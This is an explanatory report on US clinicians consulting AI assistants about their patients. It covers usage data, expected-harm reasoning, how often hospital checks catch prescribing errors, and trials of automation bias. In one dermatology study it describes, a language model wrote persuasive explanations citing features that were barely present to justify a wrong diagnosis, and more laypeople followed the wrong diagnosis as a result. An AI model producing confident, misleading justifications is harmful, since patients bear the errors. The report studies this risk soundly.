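# Clinicians Who Rely on AI Assistants for Decisions About Their Patients

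## What clinicians ask AI assistants and how the assistants answer

Physicians, nurse practitioners, pharmacists and other licensed clinicians in the United States now routinely ask AI assistants about their own patients. These programs take a question in ordinary language and write an answer within seconds. The clinician reads the answer and then prescribes, orders a test or sends the patient home. If the answer is wrong, any harm falls on the patient, who took no part in the exchange.

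An assistant's error might be less dangerous when the reader is a clinician, because training helps them spot it, or more dangerous, because they can turn it into a prescription within a minute. Which is true affects how an assistant should take in the details of a case, express doubt, cite sources and refuse. The clinicians discussed here are who they claim to be, and detecting people who lie about being doctors is a separate problem.

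### Patient-specific questions

A patient-specific question is one whose answer will guide the care of one actual patient. It may concern diagnosis: "A woman ten days past delivery has a severe headache and a blood pressure of 165/105. What must I rule out?" It may concern the choice of treatment: "A man of 74 with poor kidney function and a penicillin allergy has a urinary infection. Which antibiotic?" Or it may concern a dose: "A woman of 82 who weighs 58 kilograms has atrial fibrillation, and I want to start apixaban. How much?" (Atrial fibrillation is an irregular heart rhythm, and apixaban is a blood thinner that lowers the risk of stroke.)

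The textbook version of that last question is "What is the usual dose of apixaban in atrial fibrillation?", and the answer is 5 mg twice a day, whoever asks. The US label halves the dose for patients who meet at least two of three conditions: an age of 80 or more, a weight of 60 kilograms or less, and a serum creatinine (a blood measure of kidney function) of 1.5 mg/dL or more. The woman of 82 meets two, so she should get 2.5 mg twice a day. The label gives both doses, but answering the patient-specific question also requires matching her facts to the rule, which is possible only if the clinician supplied them. If the clinician had left out her weight and her creatinine had been normal, the same rule would have given 5 mg.

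### Kinds of assistant

The makers of general chatbots have begun to offer versions for clinicians. Fitt Insider's *Clinical AI Hits a Tipping Point* (2026) reports that OpenAI launched ChatGPT for Clinicians in the spring of 2026. The product is free to US providers and is intended for documentation, research and care workflows, according to the same article.

Retrieval tools search the medical literature and answer from it, with references. The dominant one in the United States is OpenEvidence. It accepts both general clinical questions and the details of a case, according to *OpenEvidence*, a review for health librarians by Martyniuk and McNeil (2026). Signing up requires the identification number that the federal government issues to licensed providers. Advertisements from drug and device companies pay for the service, and OpenEvidence licenses content from leading journals, according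 to *Two-thirds of US doctors now ask an AI chatbot for treatment advice*, Boing Boing's summary of NBC News reporting. When a doctor enters a patient's symptoms, the tool summarises the most likely diagnoses and then lists the ones most important not to miss, each with links to research articles, according to *Have a thorny medical question?*, a New York Times report in the Miami Herald. The report also describes two competitors: UpToDate, an older electronic reference work that now has a chatbot interface, and Doximity, a professional network for physicians, which has bought a start-up that summarises medical literature.

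Other assistants are built into the electronic patient record and can read it. *Implementation of large language models in electronic health records* (Yuksel, 2025) describes one at a European university hospital that draws on the patient's data, the hospital's own documents and medical literature. Over five months, 1,028 users held 14,910 conversations with it, mostly to find information and get help with documentation. Developers are also starting to combine literature tools with patient records. At four sites, 56 clinicians are testing ClinicalKey AI, a literature tool from the publisher Elsevier, together with patient charts. *Elsevier reports high usefulness ratings for AI that searches charts* (Health Data Management, 2026) notes that the early evaluations measured only how useful the tool seemed to the clinicians.

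An AI assistant linked from a patient's record may not be able to read that record. Mount Sinai, a New York health system, announced in March 2026 that it would link to OpenEvidence from each patient's record, but the agreement gives the company no access to patient data. Doctors still have to describe the patient, and OpenEvidence tells them to leave out identifying details. Many clinicians had adopted the app long before their employers took a position on it. A third of Mount Sinai's 9,000 doctors were already regular users when its executives found out in a meeting with OpenEvidence's leaders, according to the Miami Herald article. Stanford Medicine's *clinical ai has boomed* (2026) reports that doctors often bypass the hospital IT departments that used to decide which software they could use with patients.

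### How a language model produces an answer

All of these assistants run on large language models. A large language model is a very large set of numbers that engineers adjust, using an enormous amount of text, until the model is good at predicting the next word fragment. Engineers then train it further on example conversations and ratings so that it answers questions. To write a reply, the software gives the model the question, and the model assigns a probability to every possible next fragment. The software picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the process until the answer is complete.

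When a model completes the sentence "The dose of apixaban for this patient is", 5 starts with a high probability because most writing on apixaban in atrial fibrillation gives 5 mg. If the question says that the patient is 82 and weighs 58 kilograms, those details should shift probability toward 2.5, and in a well-trained model they usually will. But no step in this process looks up the drug label and applies its dosing rule. Recent models write out intermediate reasoning before they answer, which helps with problems like this, but they generate that reasoning fragment by fragment too.

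An AI assistant's answer can be fluent and wrong because training on well-formed prose makes nearly everything a model writes well-formed, whether or not it is true. A colleague who is unsure of a dose tends to hesitate or check a reference book, and a listener notices. But "Give 5 mg twice daily" and "Give 2.5 mg twice daily" read equally smoothly, so a clinician can't tell from the wording which one to trust.

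Retrieval adds a search before the model writes its answer. The software turns the question into a query, ranks passages from a library of papers and guidelines by how closely they match, and gives the model the closest matches along with the question. The model then writes its answer and attaches references. This is a large improvement because the input can now include the text of the apixaban label, which the model would otherwise have to reproduce from training. An assistant inside the patient record does the same with lab results and notes. A long record may exceed what a model can take in at once, so the software has to select from it or process it in pieces.

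Errors can still occur at each stage. The search may miss the relevant passage or return one about a different kind of patient, and the model may misread the right passage. *OpenEvidence Clinical Question-Answering Platform*, a systematic review of eleven early studies, found that the platform did not invent citations and performed best on questions that a guideline settled. Its accuracy varied in complex cases, its answers depended on what the search had returned, and it sometimes misinterpreted sources that it cited accurately.

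### Who asks, and about what

The best evidence on use comes from *Clinician Use of an Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Clinical Information Platform* (Patel, Finlayson, Jena and colleagues, JAMA, 15 October 2026). It covers the use of OpenEvidence from January 2024 to June 2026. In that period 952,008 verified US clinicians, 556,200 of them physicians, made about 271 million queries, according to Nonalgorithmic's *When the answer will be there* (2026). Monthly users rose from 355 to 703,265. Gesund.at's *KI im Praxisalltag* (2026) reports that queries per user also rose, from 18 a month to nearly 40. These figures imply roughly 28 million queries in June 2026, a tenth of the total for the two and a half years. The Swiss physician Jeannot reports in *OpenEvidence* (2026) that nine in ten users return from one month to the next.

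The researchers used a large language model to sort the queries by clinical purpose and topic, according to Harvard Medical School's *First Large-Scale Study Shows How Doctors Use AI in Medicine*. The breakdown covers 38.8 million queries, about a seventh of the total, and includes any errors the model made in sorting them.

| What the query concerned | Share of queries |
|---|---|
| Clinical decisions of all kinds | 51.9% |
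| Treatment and management | 33.1% |
| Drug information | 14.1% |
| Diagnosis | 13.9% |

The last three rows add up to 61.1%, so if each query received a single label, some of the queries about drugs or diagnosis must fall outside the 51.9%. A question about the right dose for one patient could easily be labeled drug information, in which case the 51.9% understates the share of queries that bear on actual care. It may also overstate that share, since a trainee may ask about treatment while studying, with no patient in mind. Jena, who had earlier been working through 90 million of the queries, told NBC News that about 60% were clinical decisions, in which a physician describes a patient's profile and other conditions and asks what to do. A fair estimate is that somewhat more than half of the queries bear on actual care. Queries about treatment clearly outnumber those about diagnosis, which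 matters because, as Jeannot points out, most published tests of such tools use diagnostic cases and exam-style questions.

Clinicians also ask many questions outside their own fields. Between 35% and 88% of queries concerned a specialty other than the clinician's own, with the highest share in emergency medicine. Part of that is probably due to how specialties are defined, because an emergency physician treats heart attacks and seizures every week, yet a query about either can count as cardiology or neurology. Even at the lowest figure, about one query in three came from someone without specialist training in its subject.

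Early-career physicians accounted for a disproportionate share of use. Those within ten years of graduation had a use ratio of 2.54, where 1 means use in proportion to their share of the workforce, and residents and fellows, who are still in training, had a ratio of 1.84. Nurse practitioners and physician assistants each averaged 44.5 queries per active month, compared with 37.1 for physicians. Oncologists, internists and family doctors used the platform more than average, while ophthalmologists, orthopaedic surgeons and radiologists used it much less.

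The logs contain only questions, so they cannot be used to determine whether an answer was right, whether the clinician followed it or what happened to the patient. Three of the paper's authors work for OpenEvidence, and JAMA's publisher licenses content to the company. Those ties would be more worrying if the paper measured quality instead of counting queries. The platform has also changed since the data ended, as the company released three new models in September 2026 (Bruce, 2026, *OpenEvidence’s new model achieves 1st perfect score on medical AI benchmark*).

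The American Medical Association's *2026 Physician Survey on Augmented Intelligence* (2026) covers use beyond this one platform. It questioned 1,692 physicians in January and February. Of the 1,342 who answered the question about their practice, 72% had adopted at least one use of AI, up from 48% in 2024. (News reports often quote 81%, which includes another 9% who were unsure what their practice offered.) Much of this use is paperwork. But the most common use was summarizing research and standards of care, at 39%, three times the share two years earlier, and 17% used AI to assist with diagnosis. The answers are self-reported.

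*Patterns of AI Use in Clinical Work by Hospitalists*, a much smaller survey, found no clear evidence that newer clinicians were more likely to use AI. It covered clinicians who care for inpatients at one large US academic hospital. In August and September 2025, 36 of the 54 respondents used AI in clinical work, including 69% of those with up to six years of practice and 61% of the rest. In a group this small, that gap could easily be due to chance. Experience may affect how much clinicians use these tools more than whether they use them at all.

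### Automation bias and two kinds of error

Automation bias is the tendency to follow an automated suggestion too readily, or to miss what the system did not mention. Psychologists and engineers studied it in aircraft cockpits well before anyone studied it in clinics. Jeannot connects it to the figures on specialty because clinicians often consult the assistant where they are least able to check its answer, which is where the bias is likely to be strongest.

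The assistant's own mistakes can be errors of commission, where it recommends something wrong, or errors of omission, where it leaves out something the patient needed. Recommending 5 mg of apixaban twice a day for the 82-year-old woman is an error of commission. Suppose the clinician had also mentioned that she takes itraconazole, an antifungal drug that raises the level of apixaban in the blood, and the assistant replied only with the correct 2.5 mg dose. That would be an error of omission, because the US label advises against combining the two drugs at that dose. A clinician could catch the 5 mg mistake by checking the label. The omission is harder to catch because every statement in the reply is true and its references check out, so the clinician would have to think of the interaction unprompted.

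## Whether a genuine expert raises or lowers the stakes of an error

Suppose an assistant gives the same wrong apixaban dose, in the same words, to a physician and to the 82-year-old woman who will take the drug. There is a good case for calling either answer the more dangerous one.

### Why the stakes might rise

The physician can read "5 mg twice daily" and sign the order at once. The woman can't act on the answer alone, because US pharmacies dispense apixaban only on prescription. To get the wrong dose, she would have to see a prescriber, who would normally work it out again from her age, weight and kidney function. That check on the chatbot is lost when the prescriber is the one asking the question.

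The patient also has less chance to object when a physician consults the AI. Someone who chooses to ask a chatbot about her own medicine knows where the advice came from and may discount it. A physician's patient may never learn that software was involved, and she will probably take the tablets because a doctor prescribed them.

A physician may also repeat an error across patients. A layperson usually asks about their own health or a relative's, but a physician who picks up a wrong dosing rule may use it on one patient with atrial fibrillation after another without asking again. Since one model serves all its users, and similar questions tend to get similar answers, the same mistake can also turn up in many clinics in the same week, whereas human colleagues who give bad advice don't all make the same mistake at once.

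This is most worrying when the question is outside the clinician's specialty, as many are. A dermatologist can legally prescribe apixaban, just as a cardiologist can, but has much less practice at it.

### Why the stakes might fall

A clinician can recognise a bad answer. Almost any physician would balk at 50 mg of apixaban, while a patient might not. The clinician has also examined the patient and can weigh the answer against what she knows about him, such as that his kidneys are getting worse and that he forgets his evening tablets. If she misses a wrong dose, she may see him again, connect his bruises with the drug and change the treatment.

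The clinician also works with people and systems that are there partly to catch her mistakes. In a hospital, software screens her drug order, a pharmacist may review it and a nurse gives the drug. These checks prevent errors. The Leapfrog Group, which surveys hospitals on safety and publishes the results, reports in its *Factsheet* (2026) that serious medication errors at one Boston hospital fell by 55%, from 10.7 to 4.9 per 1,000 patient-days, when physicians began to enter orders by computer. A person who takes ibuprofen at home on a chatbot's advice has no comparable protection.

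How much protection the clinician herself provides is less certain. AHRQ, the US federal agency for research on healthcare quality, describes the clinician as the "final filter" for AI output and warns that people are inconsistent reviewers. They watch a system less closely when it rarely fails. A plausible diagnosis makes them less likely to think of a rarer one, and they scrutinize an answer less when it matches what they already suspected. So a better assistant makes fewer mistakes, but its users may catch a smaller share of them. The next section covers trials that have measured this.

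Experts' ability to catch errors may also weaken over the years. AHRQ lists deskilling, the loss of an ability through long reliance on automation, among the risks. Nonalgorithmic points out that the young clinicians who use OpenEvidence most are still forming their judgment. Experts can spot errors only if they learned medicine well enough to do so, and until recently they all learned it without an assistant. It is unknown whether people who train with one will learn medicine well enough to spot its errors.

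### Breaking expected harm into factors

Both arguments can be right, because they concern different steps between the answer and the injury. It helps to write the steps as a product:

Expected harm per answer = chance of an error × chance that someone acts on it × chance that no later check stops it × severity for each patient × number of patients

The clinician's knowledge lowers the second factor, but the power to prescribe raises it. The pharmacist lowers the third factor, and the habit of reusing a rule raises the last. Because the factors multiply, one very small factor can outweigh several large ones.

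An error's severity is also related to the chance that someone acts on it and the chance that later checks miss it. A tenfold overdose is severe but conspicuous, so people seldom act on it and later checks usually stop it. A slightly wrong dose for someone with failing kidneys is harder to notice at every step. An average over all errors would therefore mislead, and multiplying the three factors works best for one kind of error at a time.

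In this hypothetical example, physicians receive 1,000 wrong answers about a dose, and laypeople receive the same 1,000. Every percentage in this table is invented for illustration.

| Who asks, and for what | Act on the answer | Can get the drug | Not stopped by a later check | Patients exposed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Physicians, prescription drug | 50% | 100% | 50% | 250 |
| Laypeople, prescription drug | 80% | 10% | 100% | 80 |
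| Physicians, over-the-counter drug | 50% | 100% | 50% | 250 |
| Laypeople, over-the-counter drug | 80% | 100% | 100% | 800 |

The error exposes about three times as many patients when physicians ask about the prescription drug as when laypeople do, and the ratio reverses for the over-the-counter drug. Each group is as careful in one case as in the other, so the reversal comes only from who controls access to the drug. On these numbers, the error exposes the same number of patients whichever group asks if laypeople can get the drug 31% of the time. A drug that people can easily order online or borrow from a relative may therefore belong with the over-the-counter ones, whatever its legal status.

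The figure of 250 for the over-the-counter drug relies on a generous assumption about how many errors the checks around the physicians catch, since a patient who buys tablets off a shelf may never see a pharmacist. If none of those errors were caught, the figure would be 500, still below 800.

The result could reverse if physicians repeat the error. The 250 physicians whose wrong order went through never learned that it was wrong. If each treated three more patients the same way and nobody noticed, the total would be 1,000, more than the lay figure for the over-the-counter drug.

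The same reasoning applies to advice to do nothing. If an assistant wrongly tells a man that his chest pain can wait until Monday, he can stay home without anyone's permission, just as with the over-the-counter drug. But if a physician wrongly sends him home on an assistant's advice, the systems around the physician help less than usual, because ordering software and pharmacists review orders and there is no order to review.

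The table counts exposures but not their severity. That is fair when comparing the two rows in a pair, because the drug is the same, but 250 exposures to a blood thinner may do more damage than 800 to an antacid. The table also gives both groups the same number of wrong answers. In practice, clinicians supply more of the relevant facts, which lowers the error rate, and ask harder questions, which raises it.

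### How many prescribing errors later checks stop

The invented 50% for later checks is close to the classic published figure. In *Systems Analysis of Adverse Drug Events*, Leape, Bates and colleagues (1995) followed 11 units in two Boston hospitals for six months in 1993. Nurse investigators visited each unit at least daily, asked staff about incidents and read the charts. They found 334 errors that had injured a patient or could have. Physicians made 130 of these when ordering a drug. Nurses intercepted 55 of the 130 and pharmacists eight, for a total of 63, or 48%. The share was higher for wrong doses, with 35 of 50 caught.

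The later an error entered the process, the less likely anyone was to stop it. Colleagues intercepted two of the 126 errors that arose when a nurse gave the drug. The companion paper on the same patients, *Incidence of adverse drug events and potential adverse drug events* (1995), reports an interception rate of zero at that stage. So the clinician's place in the process matters as well as the licence. If a physician asks an assistant for a dose and the answer is wrong, a pharmacist or nurse may still catch it, but almost nobody is there to catch a wrong answer when a nurse at the bedside asks how fast to run an infusion.

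The 48% is probably too high as a general estimate, because the Boston investigators relied partly on what staff told them, and staff can report only the errors they noticed. An audit avoids some of this problem because reviewers search the records afterwards for errors, including those nobody noticed at the time. Westbrook, Li and colleagues (*What are incident reports telling us?*) audited 3,291 records at two Sydney teaching hospitals and found 539 prescribing errors that were likely to harm a patient. Staff had detected 22% of them. At two Australian children's hospitals, Li, Badgery-Parker and colleagues (*Paediatric medication incident reporting*) found 2,224 potentially serious prescribing errors, of which staff had detected 26%. Forty errors in that audit had actually harmed a child, and staff had detected seven of those. That figure is low partly because errors caught early seldom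 harm anyone.

Audits are imperfect too, because a correction made in conversation may not be recorded in the chart. But staff may detect an error only after the patient has had the first dose, so not every detected error is intercepted. Hospital colleagues probably stop between a fifth and a half of dangerous prescribing errors, and perhaps more when the error is simply a wrong dose.

Smaller studies fall on both sides of that range. *The epidemiology of adverse drug events and medication errors among psychiatric inpatients* reports that staff on Japanese psychiatric wards stopped 23 of 186 potentially harmful errors (12%) before the patient got the drug. If another 166 errors that did injure someone are included, the share falls below 7%. Many of these errors arose in monitoring rather than prescribing, which makes them harder to compare. The worst results are for chemotherapy. *Characteristics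 of medication errors with parenteral cytotoxic drugs* reports that all 25 of the errors that began with a doctor's order reached the patient, and 18 of them were overdoses. But these were errors that someone later investigated, so the study may omit mistakes that a pharmacist quietly corrected.

At a Saudi primary care centre, by contrast, most errors in children's prescriptions never reached the child, according to *Prescribing Errors and Pharmacist Interventions in Paediatric Primary Health Care*. Pharmacists there looked up the reference dose and redid the calculation themselves. This kind of check probably works best against an assistant's mistake, provided that the pharmacist doesn't ask the same assistant the same question.

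Pharmacists are also effective once they have found an error. Wilkes, Kalfsvel and colleagues (2025), in *Resolution rate of prescribing errors after advice from a specialised hospital pharmacist*, examined a month of prescriptions at a Rotterdam hospital. Software and pharmacy technicians screened 145,574 of them and passed 1,914 to a pharmacist, who found 448 errors. Of the 417 the researchers could follow up, staff resolved 94% within 24 hours. That rate can't be used as the third factor in the product, because it leaves out every error that the screening missed. More than half of the errors were duplicate prescriptions, which software can find easily, and only 32 were doses that were too high.

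### What order alerts miss

Software is the only one of these checks that covers every order, and how often it catches an error depends heavily on the kind of error. In *National Trends in the Safety Performance of Electronic Health Record Systems*, Classen, Holmgren and colleagues (2020) used a test in which hospitals enter dangerous orders for made-up patients into their own systems and record whether an alert appears. In 2018 the average hospital's software flagged 65.6% of the orders, up from 53.9% in 2009. It caught 98.4% of orders for a drug to which the patient was allergic, but only 33.2% of those that were unsafe because of the patient's age and the same share of those that were unsafe because of another diagnosis. Nearly all the test orders came from real cases in which a pharmacist's review had not prevented a patient's injury or death.

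The standard that the Leapfrog Group published in April 2026 requires a hospital's software to flag at least 60% of common, serious prescribing errors, so a hospital can pass even if its software misses 40% of them.

These differences matter because of the kinds of mistakes assistants are likely to make. Both apixaban doses are ordinary, so software that only checks whether 5 mg is a normal tablet will let the order through. To catch the error, it would have to combine the woman's age with her weight or a lab result, which is the sort of check hospital software does worst. A language model's errors tend to look plausible, so they probably get past order alerts more often than the average human error, though nobody seems to have measured this directly.

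Alerts also help only when clinicians act on them. At Brigham and Women's Hospital in Boston in 2017 and 2018, clinicians overrode all of about 42,000 alerts about drugs and kidney function, according to the trade publication EHRIntelligence. Researchers agreed with 90.5% of the overrides and judged only 12.5% of the alerts recommending a dose change appropriate. But a physician who has learned that such warnings are nearly always wrong is less likely to notice a correct one, especially if an assistant has just told her that the dose is fine.

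There are fewer checks outside hospitals. In the Boston study, nurses made 55 of the 63 catches, but nobody checks a drug between the pharmacy counter and the patient taking it. In 2016 the Chicago Tribune had a physician write prescriptions for pairs of drugs that are dangerous together, and reporters took them to 255 pharmacies. Staff at 52% of the pharmacies gave no adequate warning, according to CJR's *How The Chicago Tribune used ‘rock-solid science’ to shake up pharmacies* (2017). The large chains then promised to improve, so the figure may be lower now, but it still suggests that a family doctor's wrong order has a good chance of reaching the patient.

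The figure of 250 exposed patients for physicians used an invented rate of 50%. Using published rates instead, the figure is 150 at the Boston rate for wrong doses and about 390 at the Sydney rate. Both fall between the lay figures of 80 for a prescription drug and 800 for an over-the-counter drug, so the conclusion about access still holds. The number of clinicians who act on a wrong answer is a bigger uncertainty.

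### What scale does to a small rate

The figures so far are risks per answer, and the total harm also depends on the number of answers. If clinical decisions make up the same share of all queries as of the sorted ones, clinicians asked OpenEvidence about 140 million questions about such decisions in two and a half years. If one in a thousand led to a harmful error that a clinician acted on and nobody stopped, there would have been 140,000 such errors in that period, and more than 14,000 a month at the volume of June 2026. The one-in-a-thousand rate is invented but not extreme. It would follow if 1% of answers were dangerously wrong, clinicians acted on a fifth of those, and later checks stopped half of the rest.

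Hardly anyone would notice the 140,000 errors, which come to about one for every seven clinicians who used the platform over the whole period. About six in seven could truthfully say that the assistant had never led them to harm a patient, and the rest might not know that it had. Incident reports wouldn't reveal much either. Westbrook and colleagues found reports for only 13 in every 1,000 clinically important prescribing errors. At that rate, hospitals would file about 1,800 reports on the 140,000 errors, and few would be likely to mention an assistant.

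A clinician reading one answer needs to know the risk per answer, because the number of other people asking questions that day doesn't affect her patient. The company that runs the assistant needs to know the total across all answers. Halving the rate in this example would spare 70,000 patients, although no single clinician could detect the change.

The two measures can also give different results when clinicians are compared with laypeople. In the prescription example, 1,000 wrong answers expose 250 patients if they go to physicians and 80 if they go to laypeople. But if laypeople received ten times as many wrong answers, those answers would lead to 800 exposures, compared with 250 for physicians. A maker could then have good reason to take more care over each answer to a clinician, even if most of the harm occurred among its lay users.

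### Harm and net benefit

A count of harmful errors also leaves out the errors that an assistant prevents. Physicians made many mistakes before they had assistants. Leape and colleagues traced 60% of the ordering errors in Boston to physicians not knowing enough about the drug or not knowing something important about the patient. These errors included ordering too large a sedative dose for an old person and potassium for a patient whose kidneys had failed. An assistant that can consult a drug label is well suited to the first problem. It can help with the second only if it can read the patient's record, or if the clinician knows the missing fact and types it in.

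Suppose the 140 million answers caused 140,000 harmful errors and prevented 300,000 others. Withdrawing the assistant would then leave 160,000 more patients harmed. If the answers prevented only 50,000 errors, withdrawing it would leave 90,000 fewer patients harmed. The query logs are consistent with both scenarios because they don't record what clinicians would have done without an answer.

Because a clinician can prescribe, a wrong answer is more dangerous when given to her than to a patient, and a right answer is more useful. The 82-year-old woman can do little with the knowledge that she should get 2.5 mg, except raise it with her physician. If an assistant declines to answer, the physician must still decide, and she will rely on memory, a reference work or a colleague, each of which has its own error rate. The threshold for answering, which a later section discusses, therefore depends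 on how the assistant's error rate compares with theirs, as well as on the stakes.

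## How often clinicians catch an assistant's mistakes

Researchers measure how often clinicians catch an AI's mistakes by giving them cases with known answers, showing them AI advice that is sometimes wrong, and counting how many still answer correctly. The cases are written descriptions or old scans, so no patients are harmed, and the clinicians know they are in a study. In the two experiments most like consulting an AI assistant, physicians gave a wrong final answer in between a third and two thirds of the cases where the AI was wrong, though some of them would have been wrong without it.

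### A trial with planted errors

In a seeded-error trial, researchers plant known mistakes in the AI's advice to see who follows them. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi et al., 2025) reports one with 44 physicians in Pakistan, all of whom had completed a 20-hour course on what language models can do, how to prompt them and how to evaluate their output critically. Each physician had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations and ordinary reference sources. Half of the physicians got recommendations without errors, and the other half got recommendations with deliberate errors in three of the six cases. Graders who didn't know which group a physician was in scored the diagnoses, the evidence for and against them, and the proposed next steps.

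Physicians given error-free advice scored an average of 84.9%, and those given flawed advice scored 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the gap was 14.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). The first-choice diagnosis was right in 90.5% of cases in the error-free group and 76.1% in the flawed-advice group. Physicians who had taken the course therefore still did worse when given flawed advice, but the trial can't show whether the course helped because it had no untrained group.

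The 14-point loss depends on the artificial error rate of 50%, since the assistant gave bad advice in three of the six cases. If the physicians did as well as the comparison group on the three cases with good advice, they lost about 28 points on the misleading ones, where they still put the right diagnosis first about 62% of the time. An assistant that did the same damage per error but was wrong in only one case out of 20 would lower the average by 1.4 points, so the loss per wrong answer is the more useful number.

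Even the loss per wrong answer may change with the error rate. A physician who notices a blunder in the second case has good reason to distrust the advice in the third, but few real assistants would make such a mistake so soon. If people watch a system less closely when it rarely fails, as AHRQ warns, the loss per wrong answer from a better assistant could be more than 28 points. The 28-point figure also includes physicians who never looked at the advice. About 70% of the participants in each group consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician. If the other 30% lost nothing, those who consulted it lost about 40 points per misleading case.

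Another problem is that the comparison group received correct advice, and no group worked without AI. The gap therefore includes both physicians who abandoned a correct diagnosis and physicians who would never have found it on their own. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, a newer trial with 72 physicians and ChatGPT-5.1, doesn't separate the two because it tested a warning signal and gave both groups flawed advice.

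### Mistakes the model made itself

An experiment in dermatology does separate the two kinds of physician. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) asked 46 physicians from 21 countries 16 multiple-choice questions each. The physicians answered each question alone, then saw the answer of a retrieval assistant built on the Llama 4 Scout model. They judged whether each source the assistant cited supported its answer, and then kept or changed their own. The researchers did not plant any errors in the assistant's answers, so all of its mistakes came from the model.

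Overall accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. The counts in the paper are detailed enough to work out the results separately for right and wrong advice:

| The assistant's answer | Decisions | Physician right alone | Physician right after seeing it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 644 | 473 (73%) | 577 (90%) |
| Wrong | 92 | 48 (52%) | 31 (34%) |

The physicians ended up with the right answer in 31 of the 92 cases where the assistant gave wrong advice, or about a third. In all 31, the physician already had the right answer and kept it. Physicians already had the right answer in 48 of the 92 cases, so they kept it 64.6% of the time. In the other 44 cases the physician was wrong too, and none of them switched to the right answer.

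The assistant spoiled 17 right answers in those 92 cases, or 18%. For the patient, what matters is the final decision, which was wrong 61 times. For someone deciding whether to withdraw the assistant, the 17 matter more, and the 110 answers that it corrected matter too. (Physicians also changed six right answers that the assistant had agreed with, which were probably slips.)

The 64.6% comes from only 48 decisions, and its confidence interval runs from 51% to 78%. The setting probably also helped the physicians, because they committed to an answer before seeing the assistant's and had to examine its sources before changing their minds. A busy clinician might skip examining the sources. How often the physicians kept their own answer also depended heavily on how convincing the sources looked, a problem discussed in the later section on citations.

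This choice of denominator explains much of the disagreement between published rates. The 17 reversals are 35% of the decisions in which wrong advice could have overturned a physician's right answer, but 2% of all 736 decisions. Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026), in *Stuck on Suggestions*, had 28 pathology experts estimate the percentage of tumour cells in images and found that wrong AI guidance overturned correct estimates at a rate of about 7%. They cite earlier rates of 6% to 11% across medicine. Calculating the chance of catching an error from such a rate requires knowing how often the AI was wrong and the clinician right.

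### Laypeople, students and physicians

*Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) is the main source of evidence that clinicians resist bad advice better than the public does. Nature Medicine published the study under a new title on August 4, 2026. The figures here are from the preprint, and accounts of the journal version repeat the main ones.

The researchers showed photographs of skin and an AI's diagnosis of each to 623 laypeople, 153 primary care physicians and 320 medical students. Each participant got one of four kinds of explanation. Some saw only the AI's confidence in its diagnosis. Others also saw a heatmap of the image regions that had influenced the diagnosis, a set of similar images with the same diagnosis, or an explanation written by a language model. The researchers also varied whether people saw the AI's diagnosis before or after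 making their own.

The laypeople had to tell melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer, from a harmless mole. Each judged 12 images, and the AI was right about ten of them. Their accuracy rose from 69.7% to 75.8% with the AI, but the average conceals large movements in both directions:

| What laypeople saw | Change in accuracy when the AI was right | Change when the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction and confidence only | +8.6 points | −14.6 points |
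| Heatmap | +9.5 points | −15.3 points |
| Similar images | +10.9 points | −17.0 points |
| Language-model explanation | +13.4 points | −21.1 points |

A fluent explanation from a language model made laypeople more likely to follow the AI's diagnosis, whether or not the diagnosis was right. The language model explained whatever diagnosis the AI had made. When the AI mistook a mole for melanoma, the model described irregular borders and asymmetry that were barely there.

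The physicians had the harder task of naming up to three possible diagnoses in their own words. Wrong advice changed their accuracy by an estimated two points or so at most, whatever kind of explanation came with it. Over all cases, the share of correct first choices rose by 21.5 points. Since the AI was right about four times in five and wrong advice made little difference, the gain from right advice must have been around 27 points.

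Xu and colleagues' conclusion that physicians are resilient is too strong, as is Zewe's report for MIT, in *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*, that incorrect assistance did not mislead them. Without AI, the physicians' first choice was right only 11.5% of the time, so their accuracy could not fall by 21 points, as it could for laypeople who started near 70%. Each physician saw two or three wrong predictions, or around 380 across the whole group. If the 11.5% applied to those images too, the physicians had only about 40 right first answers to lose. The test also couldn't detect when a physician replaced her own wrong diagnosis with the AI's wrong diagnosis, because both scored zero.

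The physicians also made little use of good advice. Copying the AI would have given the right diagnosis about 80% of the time, but even with its help the physicians' first choice was right about 33% of the time. The share with the right answer anywhere in their top three rose from 16.1% to nearly 60%, so they often listed the AI's diagnosis second or third. People who seldom put the AI's diagnosis first will seldom adopt its mistakes as their first choice, even if they can't recognise them.

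Accounts of the study differ on whether language-model explanations helped or hurt physicians. Compared with using no AI, physicians gained 17.7 points with these explanations and 25.8 points with the prediction alone. The explanations may therefore have helped less than the prediction alone, but both Xu and colleagues and Digital Health Insights' *When AI explains itself, does it help or hurt clinical decision-making?* (2026) note that the difference was not statistically significant. Physicians who read the explanations were more confident when they were right than when they were wrong, while their confidence without AI was almost unrelated to their accuracy.

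Comparing the physicians with the medical students is fairer, because both groups did the same task. Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* describes the students as noticeably more deferential to wrong advice. But the study counts a person as deferential if every image they got right was one that the AI also got right. A student who ignored the AI but didn't know the two or three diseases the AI had missed would also meet that definition. The students may therefore have seemed more deferential partly because they knew less. The definition also partly explains the finding that deferential participants had done worst on their own.

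### Seeing the AI's answer first

Xu and colleagues found that more physicians were deferential when they saw the AI's diagnosis before forming their own, especially when it came with a language-model explanation, where the share rose by 19 percentage points. The study assigned the order at random, so differences in physicians' knowledge should roughly cancel out. But splitting 153 physicians among four explanations and two orders leaves about 19 per group, so a 19-point difference is about four people. Final accuracy over all cases was about the same in both orders.

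A mammography study in Milan found that radiologists were almost as likely to be swayed by an AI's wrong rating when they made their own assessment first. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists* describes how Pesapane and colleagues had six breast radiologists read 200 examinations and secretly shifted 30% of the AI's ratings by one category. The radiologists followed the wrong ratings in 36.1% of cases when they saw the AI's rating first, and revised their own assessment toward the wrong rating in 33.9% when they made it first. Asking clinicians to commit themselves first is still sensible, since it takes little effort and gives them an answer to defend. But it shouldn't be the main protection, because physicians in the dermatology experiment by Chanda and colleagues had committed themselves and still gave up a third of their right answers when the assistant disagreed and was wrong.

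### Years of experience

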